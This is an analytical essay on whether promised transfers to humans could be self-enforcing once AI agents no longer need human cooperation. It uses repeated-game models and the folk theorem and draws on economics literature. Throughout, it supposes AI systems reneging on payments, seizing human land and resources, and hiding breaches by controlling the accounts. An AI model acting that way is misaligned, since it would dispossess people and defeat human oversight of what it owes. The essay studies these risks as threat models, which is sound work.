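# Self-enforcing agreements when one party becomes economically dispensable

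## Agreements that hold without a court

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps out of its own interest, with no outside authority to compel it. Economists use the idea to explain why buyers and sellers keep dealing honestly, or why firms honour unwritten understandings with their staff, when no judge could make them. The idea also applies to a situation that may arise in the future. Suppose that humans own shares and land and live on an income that someone once promised them, while AI agents do all the work that pays for it. If nobody is strong enough to enforce the promise, the AI agents could stop the payments and take the land. Would they keep paying, and if so, why?

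Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, reduced the question of whether an agreement holds without a court to one comparison. Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of its expected gains from continuing. No outsider decides whether someone has broken the agreement, assesses damages or collects them. For a buyer and a seller, the rule limits prices, because the price at every date must leave each of them enough expected future gain that neither prefers to stop. For a group of sellers, it determines when competing is more profitable than colluding.

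*A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, a book chapter by Telser (1987), opens with Machiavelli's view that a ruler may break his word when keeping it would hurt him and "the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". Telser points out that the injured party's only remedy is to end the relationship once it discovers the breach. Ending the relationship is a penalty only if the relationship was worth something to the other side. A human claim (anything humans are to keep or receive under an agreement, such as property, income or protection) therefore loses this protection if the other side no longer gains from its relationship with humans.

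### Courts and goodwill

A court can make a contract hold even if the two parties never meet again, because the penalty for cheating arrives within the single deal. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), which proposes that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, gives a small worked example. A buyer and a seller each get 1 if they do not deal and 3 if both perform. If the seller delivers and the buyer keeps the money, the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets 0, and the reverse holds if the buyer pays and the seller keeps the goods. Without a court, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so they do not deal. With a court, the cheated party sues and the cheat has to pay the price plus some costs, which leaves both with 2. Both therefore perform, since performing gets them 3.

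A court can enforce a contract only if it is stronger than the parties. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AI systems could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other. If one side attacked and won, there would be no court left to enforce the contract, and perhaps no one left on the losing side to sue.

McMillan and Woodruff (2000), in *Private Order Under Dysfunctional Public Order*, note that market players sometimes prefer private arrangements even in countries where the legal system works well. Benson argues that third parties other than the state can enforce promises, and that a promise can be credible even without third-party enforcement.

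Someone who keeps a promise out of goodwill pays because they care about the person they are paying, and may keep paying at a loss. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a way to distinguish goodwill from exchange. In its model, the AI's payoff is a weighted average of how far it achieves its own goal and how well humans do. If the relationship would still leave both sides better off than they would be without each other when the weight on humans is zero, it rests on exchange; if not, it rests on care. The same test works for a promised income. If the income would stop once the weight fell to zero, the agreement was not self-enforcing, however reliably the money had arrived until then. AI systems may turn out to care about humans, but that is a separate question from whether an agreement would hold if they did not.

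### A small model of the promise

A simple repeated game makes the comparison exact. The game has no fixed last period. In each period, the AI side produces A alone, or A + s if humans cooperate. The joint surplus, s, is what the two sides produce together beyond what they would produce apart. Humans cooperate first. The AI side then holds all of A + s and either pays humans a transfer t or keeps everything. If it does not pay, humans stop cooperating permanently.

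The transfer t includes both what the AI side hands over and what it could seize but leaves alone, such as land. In this simplified model, humans lose nothing by cooperating, and their payoff is only what they receive or keep under the agreement.

| Choice of the AI side | This period | Every later period |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | AI side: A + s − t; humans: t | AI side: A + s − t; humans: t |
| Does not pay | AI side: A + s; humans: 0 | AI side: A; humans: 0 |

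If the AI side does not pay, it saves t once but is worse off by s − t in every later period. For example, suppose A = 100, s = 20 and t = 5. An AI side that pays gets 115 each period. One that breaks the agreement gets 120 in that period, which is 5 more, and 100 in each later period, which is 15 less.

How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor δ, the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party puts on the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 15 next period counts as 13.5 today, the same loss a period later counts as 12.15, and the endless series adds up to 135. That is far more than a gain of 5, so the AI side pays. With δ = 0.2, the series adds up to only 3.75, and the AI side breaks the agreement. A low δ may reflect impatience or a good chance that the dealings will soon end.

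Humans in this model follow a trigger strategy. They cooperate as long as the AI side has always paid, and they stop permanently after the first missed payment. Real people would probably relent eventually, but permanent refusal is the harshest response available to a party that can only withhold cooperation. An agreement that fails under this threat would therefore also fail under a milder one.

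A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can, and this limits what they can threaten. For the AI side it is A, because the most humans can do is withdraw. For humans it is 0, because the AI side can refuse ever to pay. Humans can therefore lower the AI side's payoff by at most s − t, from A + s − t to A. As s shrinks, so does the largest transfer that the threat can protect, and at s = 0 any positive transfer leaves the AI side worse off than the punishment would.

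A threat must also be one the threatener would carry out. Suppose humans announced that they would burn their own crops after a missed payment. If the fire hurt them and changed nothing else, they would have no reason to light it when the time came, and the AI side could ignore the announcement. Game theorists rule out empty threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point, including while carrying out a punishment.

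Withdrawal passes this test. Once the AI side has missed a payment, humans expect never to receive another, so they gain nothing by coming back. The AI side expects them never to come back, so it gains nothing by paying. (Both would be better off if they could agree to forget the whole thing and start again, which is a real weakness of the threat while s is still positive.)

Economists have largely taken "self-enforcing" to mean this kind of equilibrium. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who modelled employment as a repeated game between a firm and a worker, took from the game theorist Robert Aumann the idea that a game's equilibria are its self-enforcing agreements. According to Panov (2022), in *Agreements of Continuous Time Games*, such an agreement must specify a path that the players follow if nobody deviates and a further path for every possible sequence of deviations. The agreement is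 self-enforcing if neither player could do better by deviating after any history, including one with earlier deviations. So a promise to pay humans an income is incomplete unless it also specifies what happens after each missed payment.

The theory identifies which agreements could hold, but not which one the parties will reach. Rasmusen (1999) notes in a review of *Economic Games and Strategic Behavior* that games of this type have infinitely many subgame-perfect equilibria. In the model above, these can include one where humans cooperate and the AI side pays 5, one where humans cooperate and the AI side pays 4, and one where nobody ever cooperates or pays.

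The order of moves also puts humans at a disadvantage, because they contribute first and then wait. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied a similarly lopsided relationship, in which one party can commit to the current agreement while the other can renege. He proved that every efficient sequence of such agreements reaches, after a finite number of dates, the continuation that is best for the party able to renege, which here is the AI side. The model keeps t constant for simplicity, but Ray's result suggests that if the two sides could adjust it, the terms would tend to shift in the AI side's favour even while humans were still useful.

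### Why the question arises about AI

A common hope is that trade will keep humans safe. If AI systems gain from dealing with humans, robbing or killing humans would end those gains. In Salib and Goldstein's model, either side can gain 5,000 by attacking once or 3 a round by continuing to trade. After 1,667 rounds, trade has yielded more than the attack would have.

The paper leaves out discounting and says that including it would generally only mean more rounds were needed, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of rounds is sufficient. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.99 per round, an endless run of 3s is worth only 300 today, well short of 5,000. Trade wins only if δ is at least 0.9994. That may be reasonable if a round is one small contract among thousands in a day, and the paper does describe its numbers as schematic. Still, much of the safety in the example depends on assuming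 that the AI side is very patient.

The worry is that trade will end once one party is no longer useful to the other. Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans come to have nothing to offer, private law rights would not keep them safe, and AI systems would do best by seizing human resources at once. They think this point may be far off and may never come. Mohseni expects the AI's dependence on humans to decline as its capability grows, though he states this as an assumption.

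People disagree about whether humans will become economically dispensable and what would protect them if they did. Mohseni collects most of the positions. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid human jobs may survive because the total amount of AI is limited, but that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks that people's care for other people gives humans a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient because humans set their goals. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the most important thing is a law that all parties accept, under which humans can live off what they own. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton holds that AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Jan Kulveit and coauthors argue that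 states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation removes this reason. Matthew Barnett replies to the pessimists that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

Barnett's point is fair, but it protects some human claims better than others. An AI that wants nothing humans have gives up nothing by leaving them alone, and Mohseni agrees that humans would then lose nothing if bargaining failed. But the humans in the opening case hold land and expect an income from what the AI agents produce, and the agents' having no reason to harm them doesn't give the agents a reason to pay that income.

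Mohseni holds that, unless the AI cares about humans, they stay as well off as they were before AI only while it depends on what they supply or while they can impose costs on it that are large relative to what it can produce. The model above covers only whether the AI side pays a given t, so an agreement could hold indefinitely and still leave humans poorer than they were before AI.

### Who the AI side is

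"The AI side" could be a single system, many systems, or the people who own them. The table above is the same for all three, but the answer to the opening question may differ.

Salib and Goldstein model AI systems as one player, and they suspect this may be realistic. Millions of copies of a system act as one decision-maker if they share goals and can coordinate, and the first highly capable system might crowd out investment in rivals. With only one AI player, human withdrawal is the only penalty in the model, because there is no other party to object.

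If there are many AI systems, the others might punish one that cheats humans. They might also compete for human cooperation, but Mohseni finds that such competition raises the human share only up to the value of what humans contribute, so it does not help humans who contribute nothing. Having many systems also creates a danger. If systems that keep more resources multiply faster, those that leave humans nothing will displace the generous ones unless the expected penalty for cheating is at least as large as the share the generous ones give up. For example, if generous systems leave humans 5 percent of their resources and a cheat loses half of its own when caught, monitors have to catch at least one cheat in ten.

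If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the agreement is whoever controls it. A is what the owners' machines produce without anyone else's help, s is what other people's cooperation adds, and goodwill is how much the owners care about everyone else. Because owners are people, a court may still be able to compel them, at least until they also control the means of force. This case also shows that humans are not always a single party. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group controls something the AI depends on, such as chips and their supply chain. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. Everyone else has to rely on being cared about much earlier.

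## What it means to be economically dispensable

In the small model above, the largest promise that humans could protect depended on the joint surplus, s. A party is economically dispensable when s is zero, meaning that the two sides produce the same total together as they would apart. Suppose the AI side alone produces 10 a year, humans alone produce 1, and both together produce 11. Humans are then dispensable to the AI side, which does no better with them than without them. They might still grow their own food and mend their own roofs, and they can live on the 1 they make.

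### Dividing 11 between two parties

Cooperative game theory studies how a group could divide what its members make. It assumes that members can sign binding agreements, so it does not address enforcement, but it is useful for working out what each member contributes. The Shapley value, one rule for dividing the total, gives each player the average of what it would add across every order in which the players could join. Humans add 1 whether they join first, making 1 by themselves, or second, raising the AI side's total from 10 to 11. Their Shapley value is therefore 1, and the AI side's is 10.

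The core is the set of divisions that no player or group could improve on by walking away. Humans would walk away from anything below 1, and the AI side from anything below 10. Since there is only 11 to share, the only division in the core is again 10 for the AI side and 1 for humans.

Humans do better in the earlier example, where the AI side made 100 alone, humans made nothing alone, and s was 20. Humans add 0 if they join first and 20 if they join second, so their Shapley value is 10. The core contains every division in which they get between 0 and 20, including the transfer of 5. Mohseni measures the AI's independence as the share of its full output that it could produce without humans, which here is 100 out of 120, or five sixths. An AI that doesn't care about humans would give up at most the remaining sixth to keep them working.

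Now go back to the 10 and the 1, and suppose that humans can't produce even the 1. The total is 10, and humans add nothing in either order. They have become a null player, one who adds nothing to any group it joins. Their Shapley value is 0 by design, because Shapley required that a null player get nothing. The core also leaves them with 0, because the AI side would walk away from any division that gave it less than 10. (In repeated games with several players, a null player can do better than this.)

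What humans can produce alone may be 1 or 0, depending on who holds the land. A farmer needs soil and water to produce 1, and would be left with 0 if AI agents took the field. Cooperative game theory starts from what each side can produce alone, so it can't explain why the AI side would let the farmer keep the field. Assigning humans a 1 therefore already assumes that they have a claim to keep the means to produce for themselves.

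### Wages, property and the power to do harm

A low wage does not prove that a group is dispensable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy as a large set of tasks that vary in complexity. People can do all of them, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so neglecting any of them holds back the rest. In one example, machines are ten times as plentiful as human labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do ten elevenths of them (about 91 percent). At that point a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of machinery, and further automation changes neither total output nor the wage.

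The amount the machines could produce if all the people left does change. Korinek and Suh don't calculate this amount, but it follows from their equations. In the units used here, full automation gives the same 10, 1 and 11 as before.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines alone | Humans alone | Together | Joint surplus (s) | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
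| 100 percent | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

When machines can do 95 percent of tasks, slightly more than half of human labour goes into the tasks they can't do, and the rest works alongside them. If one person leaves, a colleague takes over their work and a machine takes the colleague's place, so the economy loses only what one person earns. If everyone leaves, nobody does the last 5 percent of tasks and output falls from 11 to 0. People are therefore replaceable individually but not as a group. If they bargained as a single party, their Shapley value would be 6, but a competitive labour market pays them 1. Mohseni proves a similar result for groups. If the AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have if bargaining failed, however badly the AI needs the input.

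Someone who contributes only property is dispensable if no one can enforce their right to it. Suppose a landlord does no work but owns a field where a tenant grows 10 units a year, and the tenant would grow only 2 without the field. If a court will evict the tenant on request, the landlord's permission is worth 8 a year, which the two can share. If no one can evict the tenant, the tenant can grow 10 without the landlord's consent, so the landlord is dispensable and any rent is a pure transfer. A simple test is whether production could continue if the owner disappeared. It could with a field or a data centre, but not with a surgeon's skill, which would disappear with the surgeon.

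Humans who add nothing economically may still be able to do damage, and that threat can lead the AI to pay them. But Mohseni points out that an AI that pays only for this reason would be better off if there were no humans.

A retired worker on a pension adds nothing to this year's output and is dispensable in the sense used here. Forty years of useful work don't change this, because Telser's comparison includes only what the payer expects to gain from now on. The pensioner may still own a house and have a vote.

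A single merchant among thousands in a port is also close to dispensable. If she stops coming, others serve her customers, and a ruler who cheats only her loses almost nothing. The merchants as a group are not dispensable, which is why a guild could protect its members.

A draught horse could still pull a plough after farmers had tractors, but it also had to eat. Whether a party is dispensable therefore depends on the cost of keeping it alive as well as the work it does. If a horse does work worth 1 and eats feed worth 2, its owner is better off without it. Horses had no pasture of their own and no way to make their owners provide for them. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The same could happen to people if the land and energy that keep them alive would produce more in other uses, and if they had no secure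 hold on either.

### Work in a fully automated economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what would happen to wages and growth if computers could eventually do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and if the supply of compute grew without limit. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the first condition. It includes physical work, because computers can control machines. Restrepo doesn't assume that every task would take little compute. An AI therapist, for instance, might need an enormous amount to make up for the lack of a human touch.

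He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and writing novels probably isn't. A fixed number of people can't keep up with an economy that grows without limit, so computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work. People may work alongside them and keep some supplementary work to themselves.

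Once this has happened, total output is the sum of what compute produces and what people add. Before, the two multiplied each other, so more machines made each worker more valuable. Now a worker is worth the compute their work saves. Suppose an hour of plumbing would take 9 units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce 0.1 units of output. A plumber then earns 0.9 units of output an hour, because employers would use compute if the wage were higher. Wages in purely human supplementary work stay below a similar ceiling. They remain positive but stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

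Humans in Restrepo's economy may not be strictly dispensable, because a share close to zero can still reflect a positive contribution. In an extended version of the plumbing example, each unit of output takes one hour of plumbing and one hour of bookkeeping, and an hour of bookkeeping takes only 1 unit of compute. An AI side with 1,000 units of compute makes 100 units of output on its own. Humans with ten hours of labour make 5 on their own by splitting their time between the two tasks. If humans do only plumbing and leave the bookkeeping to computers, the two sides together make 109, which is 4 more than they make separately, so s is 4. Doubling the compute raises the AI side's own output to 200 and the total to 209, and s is still 4. This gain comes from what economists call comparative advantage. It is missing from Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy because people there are no better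 at one task than another, relative to machines.

The surplus of 4 gives humans little protection. At the market wage, they earn 9 for their ten hours and the AI side keeps 100, the same as it would have without them, so it would lose nothing if they went on strike. Humans could earn a living this way, but they couldn't protect a dividend or pension on top of their wages by threatening to stop work.

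Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they do today, so the rest of the economy has to offer them at least that much. The same reasoning guaranteed humans their 1 in the core. It works if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AGI would also have to compete for land and energy. Restrepo answers that AGI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he says, wages and returns to land combined would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is reassuring only if people would keep what they own, which a self-enforcing agreement has to ensure.

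In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth however capable AI becomes. Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy already has some, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also question Restrepo's assumption that workers are paid what they add to output, because shareholders of AI firms could become powerful enough to pay them less.

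Other economists reject the premise that machines will do all the necessary work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to include physical tasks that remain hard to automate, and finds that labour can then keep a positive share of income even with unlimited computing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI output as the lasting bottleneck, and concludes that humans would be missed. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but if human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse once machines reach it. Economists therefore disagree mostly about whether any necessary work will stay human, and much less about what happens if none does.

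### Why states and firms looked after people

People get more than wages from being useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep governments and economies roughly in line with their interests both deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because neither can run without them. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

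AI could remove these reasons one at a time. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to gain from educating its citizens, and automated security forces would be less likely to disobey than human ones. Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution could make the problem worse, because people living on state payments would depend more on a state that needs them less. Even if the payments were generous, recipients would have lost one way to make the state keep paying.

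Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. Customers' preference for humans, a common reason for expecting some jobs to survive, may therefore not be enough to save them. In Drago and Laine's example, parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but a government that earns nothing from an educated population has little financial reason to pay for the schools.

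The main evidence comes from states that live on oil or minerals instead of taxing their citizens, and it is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Norway has saved over $300,000 per person in its oil fund.

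A government that doesn't need its people's work may still treat them well. Eibl and Hertog trace welfare spending in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt, which can hurt a government whether or not it needs people's work. Norway already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine accept both points, but they expect AI surveillance and drones to make revolt much harder, and they doubt that many countries could copy Norway. Oil states are also a mild test of dispensability, because they still need people to pump the oil and staff the army.

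*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which it considers very unlikely because society can slow technological development. This is a reason to doubt that human work will stop mattering soon, or at all, but not a reason to expect humans to be treated well if it does.

### How much AI still relies on people

Restrepo works out what would follow from full automation, as do Korinek and Suh, but none of them measures how close it is. Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on humans: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Neither has arrived as of late 2026, and people still build and repair the chip plants, power stations and data centres that AI systems depend on.

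Estimates that Restrepo cites give a rough sense of scale. A human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and in 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, put the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. The stock of computing has grown since then, and raw operations are a poor guide to who can do a given job, but on these numbers labour's share would not be near zero. Restrepo's long-run figure for computing is 10^54, which would make all human brains together negligible.

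Cost also keeps people in work. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Svanberg and coauthors that, for many tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. The estimate covers only computer vision and predates the current generation of AI systems, so it doesn't show how long people will stay cheaper at writing software or doing research.

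Progress in a single field can also be misleading. If AI systems did all AI research but people still had to replace failed power equipment, the AI systems would eventually produce nothing without people, just as machines that could do 95 percent of tasks produced nothing alone. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires humans, as well as how capable the systems are.

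How soon a withdrawal would hurt also matters. A data centre stops almost at once without electricity, but it can run for years without new chips. In the earlier example, with δ = 0.9, an AI side that stopped paying gained 5 once and then lost 15 in every later period, a loss worth 135. If it could instead run on existing equipment for ten periods before its output fell, it would save 5 in each of those periods. The savings would be worth 32.6 today and the later losses 52.3, so it would still do better to pay. If the equipment lasted fifteen periods, the savings would be worth 39.7 and the losses only 30.9, so the AI side would stop paying even though it still needed humans in the long run.

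## What the folk theorem says when one side contributes nothing

The calculations so far have tested one payment at a time. The folk theorem more generally identifies the divisions of the gains that sufficiently patient parties could keep to without a court. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published one.

The theorem is about payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it. In the running example, suppose the AI side makes A = 100 alone and the joint surplus s is 10. The two sides have at most 110 to divide in each period, so 105 for the AI side and 5 for humans is feasible, but 105 and 20 is not. Payoffs can also be averages over time, so the AI side could give humans 5 on average by paying 4 in one period and 6 in the next. Payoffs are individually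 rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, which is 100 for the AI side and 0 for humans.

### Two versions of the theorem

A Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that when the game is repeated, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for all of them than such an equilibrium. They use the trigger strategy described earlier, keeping to the agreement until somebody breaks it and then returning permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. In the running example, that equilibrium is for humans to stay away and the AI side to pay nothing.

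Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the range of sustainable outcomes by proving that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each more than its minmax payoff. After a breach, each player holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the agreement. If either player departs from the punishment, the punishment restarts.

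This version can cover more outcomes than Friedman's, because a player's minmax payoff may be lower than its payoff in a one-shot equilibrium. In the running example the two versions cover the same outcomes, because the worst humans can do to the AI side is withdraw, and they already do that in the one-shot equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin's proof does show that humans needn't withdraw forever. Suppose s = 10, t = 5 and δ = 0.95. A missed payment saves the AI side 5, and each period of withdrawal then costs it 5. One period of withdrawal isn't quite enough to deter a missed payment, because a loss of 5 next period counts as only 4.75 today, but two periods are. Larger transfers need longer punishments. A transfer of 9 needs 13 periods of withdrawal, and a transfer of 9.5 needs permanent withdrawal.

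"Sufficiently patient" means that δ is above a threshold, itself below 1, beyond which a given outcome can hold. The threshold differs between outcomes and need not be close to 1. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a prisoner's dilemma, the players cheat each other in every period if δ is below one half. At one half, many other equilibria appear, including one where both always cooperate.

Patience here also depends on how likely the game is to continue. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, writes δ as (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the rate at which a player discounts later payoffs and ω is the chance that the game ends after each period. A δ of 0.95 could therefore describe an AI side that discounts later payoffs by 2 percent a period and sees a 3.1 percent chance each period that its dealings with humans will end.

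### The largest transfer that can hold

The running example is simple enough that we can calculate the limit exactly. The easiest way is to compare average payoffs per period, which give the first period a weight of 1 − δ and all later periods together a weight of δ, or 5 percent and 95 percent at δ = 0.95.

An AI side that keeps the agreement gets A + s − t in every period, so this is also its average. An AI side that breaks the agreement gets A + s in the first period and A in every later one. Keeping the agreement pays if

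A + s − t ≥ (1 − δ)(A + s) + δA.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

A + s − t ≥ A + s − δs.

Subtracting A + s from both sides leaves −t ≥ −δs, or

t ≤ δs.

The AI side will therefore pay at most a fraction δ of the surplus s. At δ = 0.95, the limit is 9.5 if s is 10, 0.95 if s is 1, and 0 if s is 0.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, states Friedman's condition as the requirement that a player's gain from a breach be no more than δ/(1 − δ) times what it loses in each later period. Here the gain is t and the loss in each later period is s − t, so t ≤ (s − t)δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to the same limit as before, t ≤ δs.

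A has dropped out of the result, so the AI side's wealth doesn't matter. An AI side that makes a million alone has no more reason to pay than one that makes 100, if humans add 10 in both cases. Mohseni argues that growth makes humans cheap to satisfy but gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to satisfy them. He is replying to the argument that AI will make the economy so rich that supporting humans will cost almost nothing. In his model, too, the AI's capability cancels out, because it raises what the AI gains from human cooperation and what the AI can make alone by the same factor. The largest share of resources that the AI would give up therefore stays the same.

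### A range of possible agreements

As in the earlier example, many transfers below the limit of 9.5 could hold just as well, and the theorem doesn't determine which transfer will occur. Wolitzky mentions the related problem of how players come to coordinate on one equilibrium, which the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the "missing choreographer" problem.

Patience may even work against humans when the two sides bargain over the split. A patient AI side can credibly promise a larger transfer, because it cares more about losing future surplus. But according to Mohseni, patience also gives the AI bargaining power, as do speed and the ability to commit. In his model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power and no care for humans pays them only enough to keep them working or to match what they could get without an agreement, whichever is more. In the running example both amounts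 are zero, because humans give up nothing by cooperating and receive nothing without an agreement. A patient AI side may therefore agree to pay far less than the most it could be trusted to pay.

A long record of payments wouldn't guarantee that they continue either. Rasmusen proved that, if players are patient enough and the game satisfies a technical condition, any behaviour over a finite number of periods is consistent with some subgame-perfect equilibrium. An AI side that has paid 5 a year for fifty years might be in an equilibrium where it pays 5 forever, or in one where the payment drops to almost nothing in year 51. Someone who expects the payments to continue therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that continuing is an equilibrium.

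More encouragingly, his result also implies that a small but lasting surplus can support a large payment in an emergency, because a player may accept less than its minmax payoff for a while if later periods make up for it. Suppose the AI side normally pays humans 5 out of a surplus of 10 and keeps the other 5, and an unexpected disaster leaves humans needing much more for one year. Losing its 5 in every later year would cost the AI side 95 in today's terms, so it would pay up to 95 to keep the relationship going. That would leave it with 15 that year, far below the 100 it could make alone.

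### When the surplus is zero

Now suppose that s falls to 0. The AI side makes 100 with or without humans. If humans can't harm it, they can't push it below 100, so its minmax payoff is everything it can produce. For both sides to get more than their minmax payoffs, the AI side would have to get more than 100 and humans more than 0, which is impossible when the total is 100.

On a graph with the AI side's payoff on the horizontal axis and the human payoff on the vertical axis, the outcomes that are both feasible and individually rational form a triangle. When s is 10, its corners are (100, 0), (110, 0) and (100, 10). When s is 1, they are (100, 0), (101, 0) and (100, 1). When s is 0, only the point (100, 0) remains.

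The folk theorem is still true at this point, but no outcome meets its conditions. That doesn't by itself prove that the AI side will stop paying, because the theorem may not identify every sustainable outcome. A simpler fact, which Fudenberg and Maskin state before their theorems, rules out payment. In any equilibrium, each player must average at least its minmax payoff, because otherwise it could do better by looking after itself. If the AI side must average at least 100 and can never get more than 100, it can't pay anything in any period. That includes the emergency payment, since there is no later surplus to make up for it.

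Other ways of arranging cooperation run into the same difficulty. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents built on large language models in social dilemmas, compares several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, including repetition and a mediator that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it. It includes a theorem that each mechanism can support outcomes that improve on an equilibrium of the original game without making any player worse off. At s = 0, a transfer to humans makes the AI side worse off than it is in the equilibrium where it pays nothing, so the theorem does not show that any of these mechanisms can support the transfer.

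### How far patience helps

An AI system that doesn't age might be far more patient than any person, which helps sustain an agreement as long as humans contribute something. Rearranging t ≤ δs gives δ ≥ t/s, so t/s is the minimum patience needed for a transfer of t. A transfer of 5 needs a δ of 0.5 if s is 10, about 0.83 if s is 6, and about 0.98 if s is 5.1. If s is 5 or less, no δ below 1 is enough.

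Patience therefore brings the largest possible transfer close to s but never above it. At δ = 0.999, losing a surplus of 10 in every future period would reduce the AI side's payoff by 9,990 in today's terms, and losing a surplus of 1 would reduce it by 999. If the surplus is 0, the AI side loses nothing, however patient it is.

In principle, humans could still gain something from a very small surplus, unlike a surplus of zero. If s is 0.01 and the AI side is extremely patient, humans could secure almost all of the 0.01. Whether they could live on it depends on how large a unit is, since even a ten-thousandth of a very large economy could feed a lot of people.

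### Breaches that humans notice late

The limit δs assumes that humans withdraw in the period after a missed payment. That is reasonable for a pension, since a pensioner knows at once when the money doesn't arrive. It is less reasonable for a claim to 5 percent of all output, because humans would need to know total output, and the AI side may be the only one keeping the accounts. A shareholder could likewise keep every share while the AI side moved the profits elsewhere.

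Suppose that the AI side can keep the whole surplus for L periods before humans notice and withdraw. The earlier calculation is the case L = 1. The first L periods now have a weight of 1 − δ^L in the average, and all later periods have a weight of δ^L. Keeping the agreement pays if

A + s − t ≥ (1 − δ^L)(A + s) + δ^L A,

which reduces, by the same steps as before, to

t ≤ δ^L s.

With s = 10, δ = 0.95 and L = 10, the limit falls from 9.5 to about 6.0. A transfer of 5 is sustainable with a delay of up to 13 periods.

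Spare equipment also delays the harm to the AI side, by letting it carry on for a while after humans withdraw. This delay adds to the time humans take to notice a breach. If they took ten periods to notice and the equipment lasted another ten, the limit would be about 3.6.

| Largest transfer that can hold | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10, L = 1 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.99 |
| s = 10, L = 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
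| s = 10, L = 50 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| s = 1, L = 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| s = 0, any L | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any fixed L, the limit approaches s as δ approaches 1, so patience can make up for a delay but not for a missing surplus. For any fixed δ below 1, however, a long enough delay brings the limit close to zero. The delay therefore has to be short relative to the AI side's patience, and it isn't enough to know that the AI side is patient and that humans will find out eventually.

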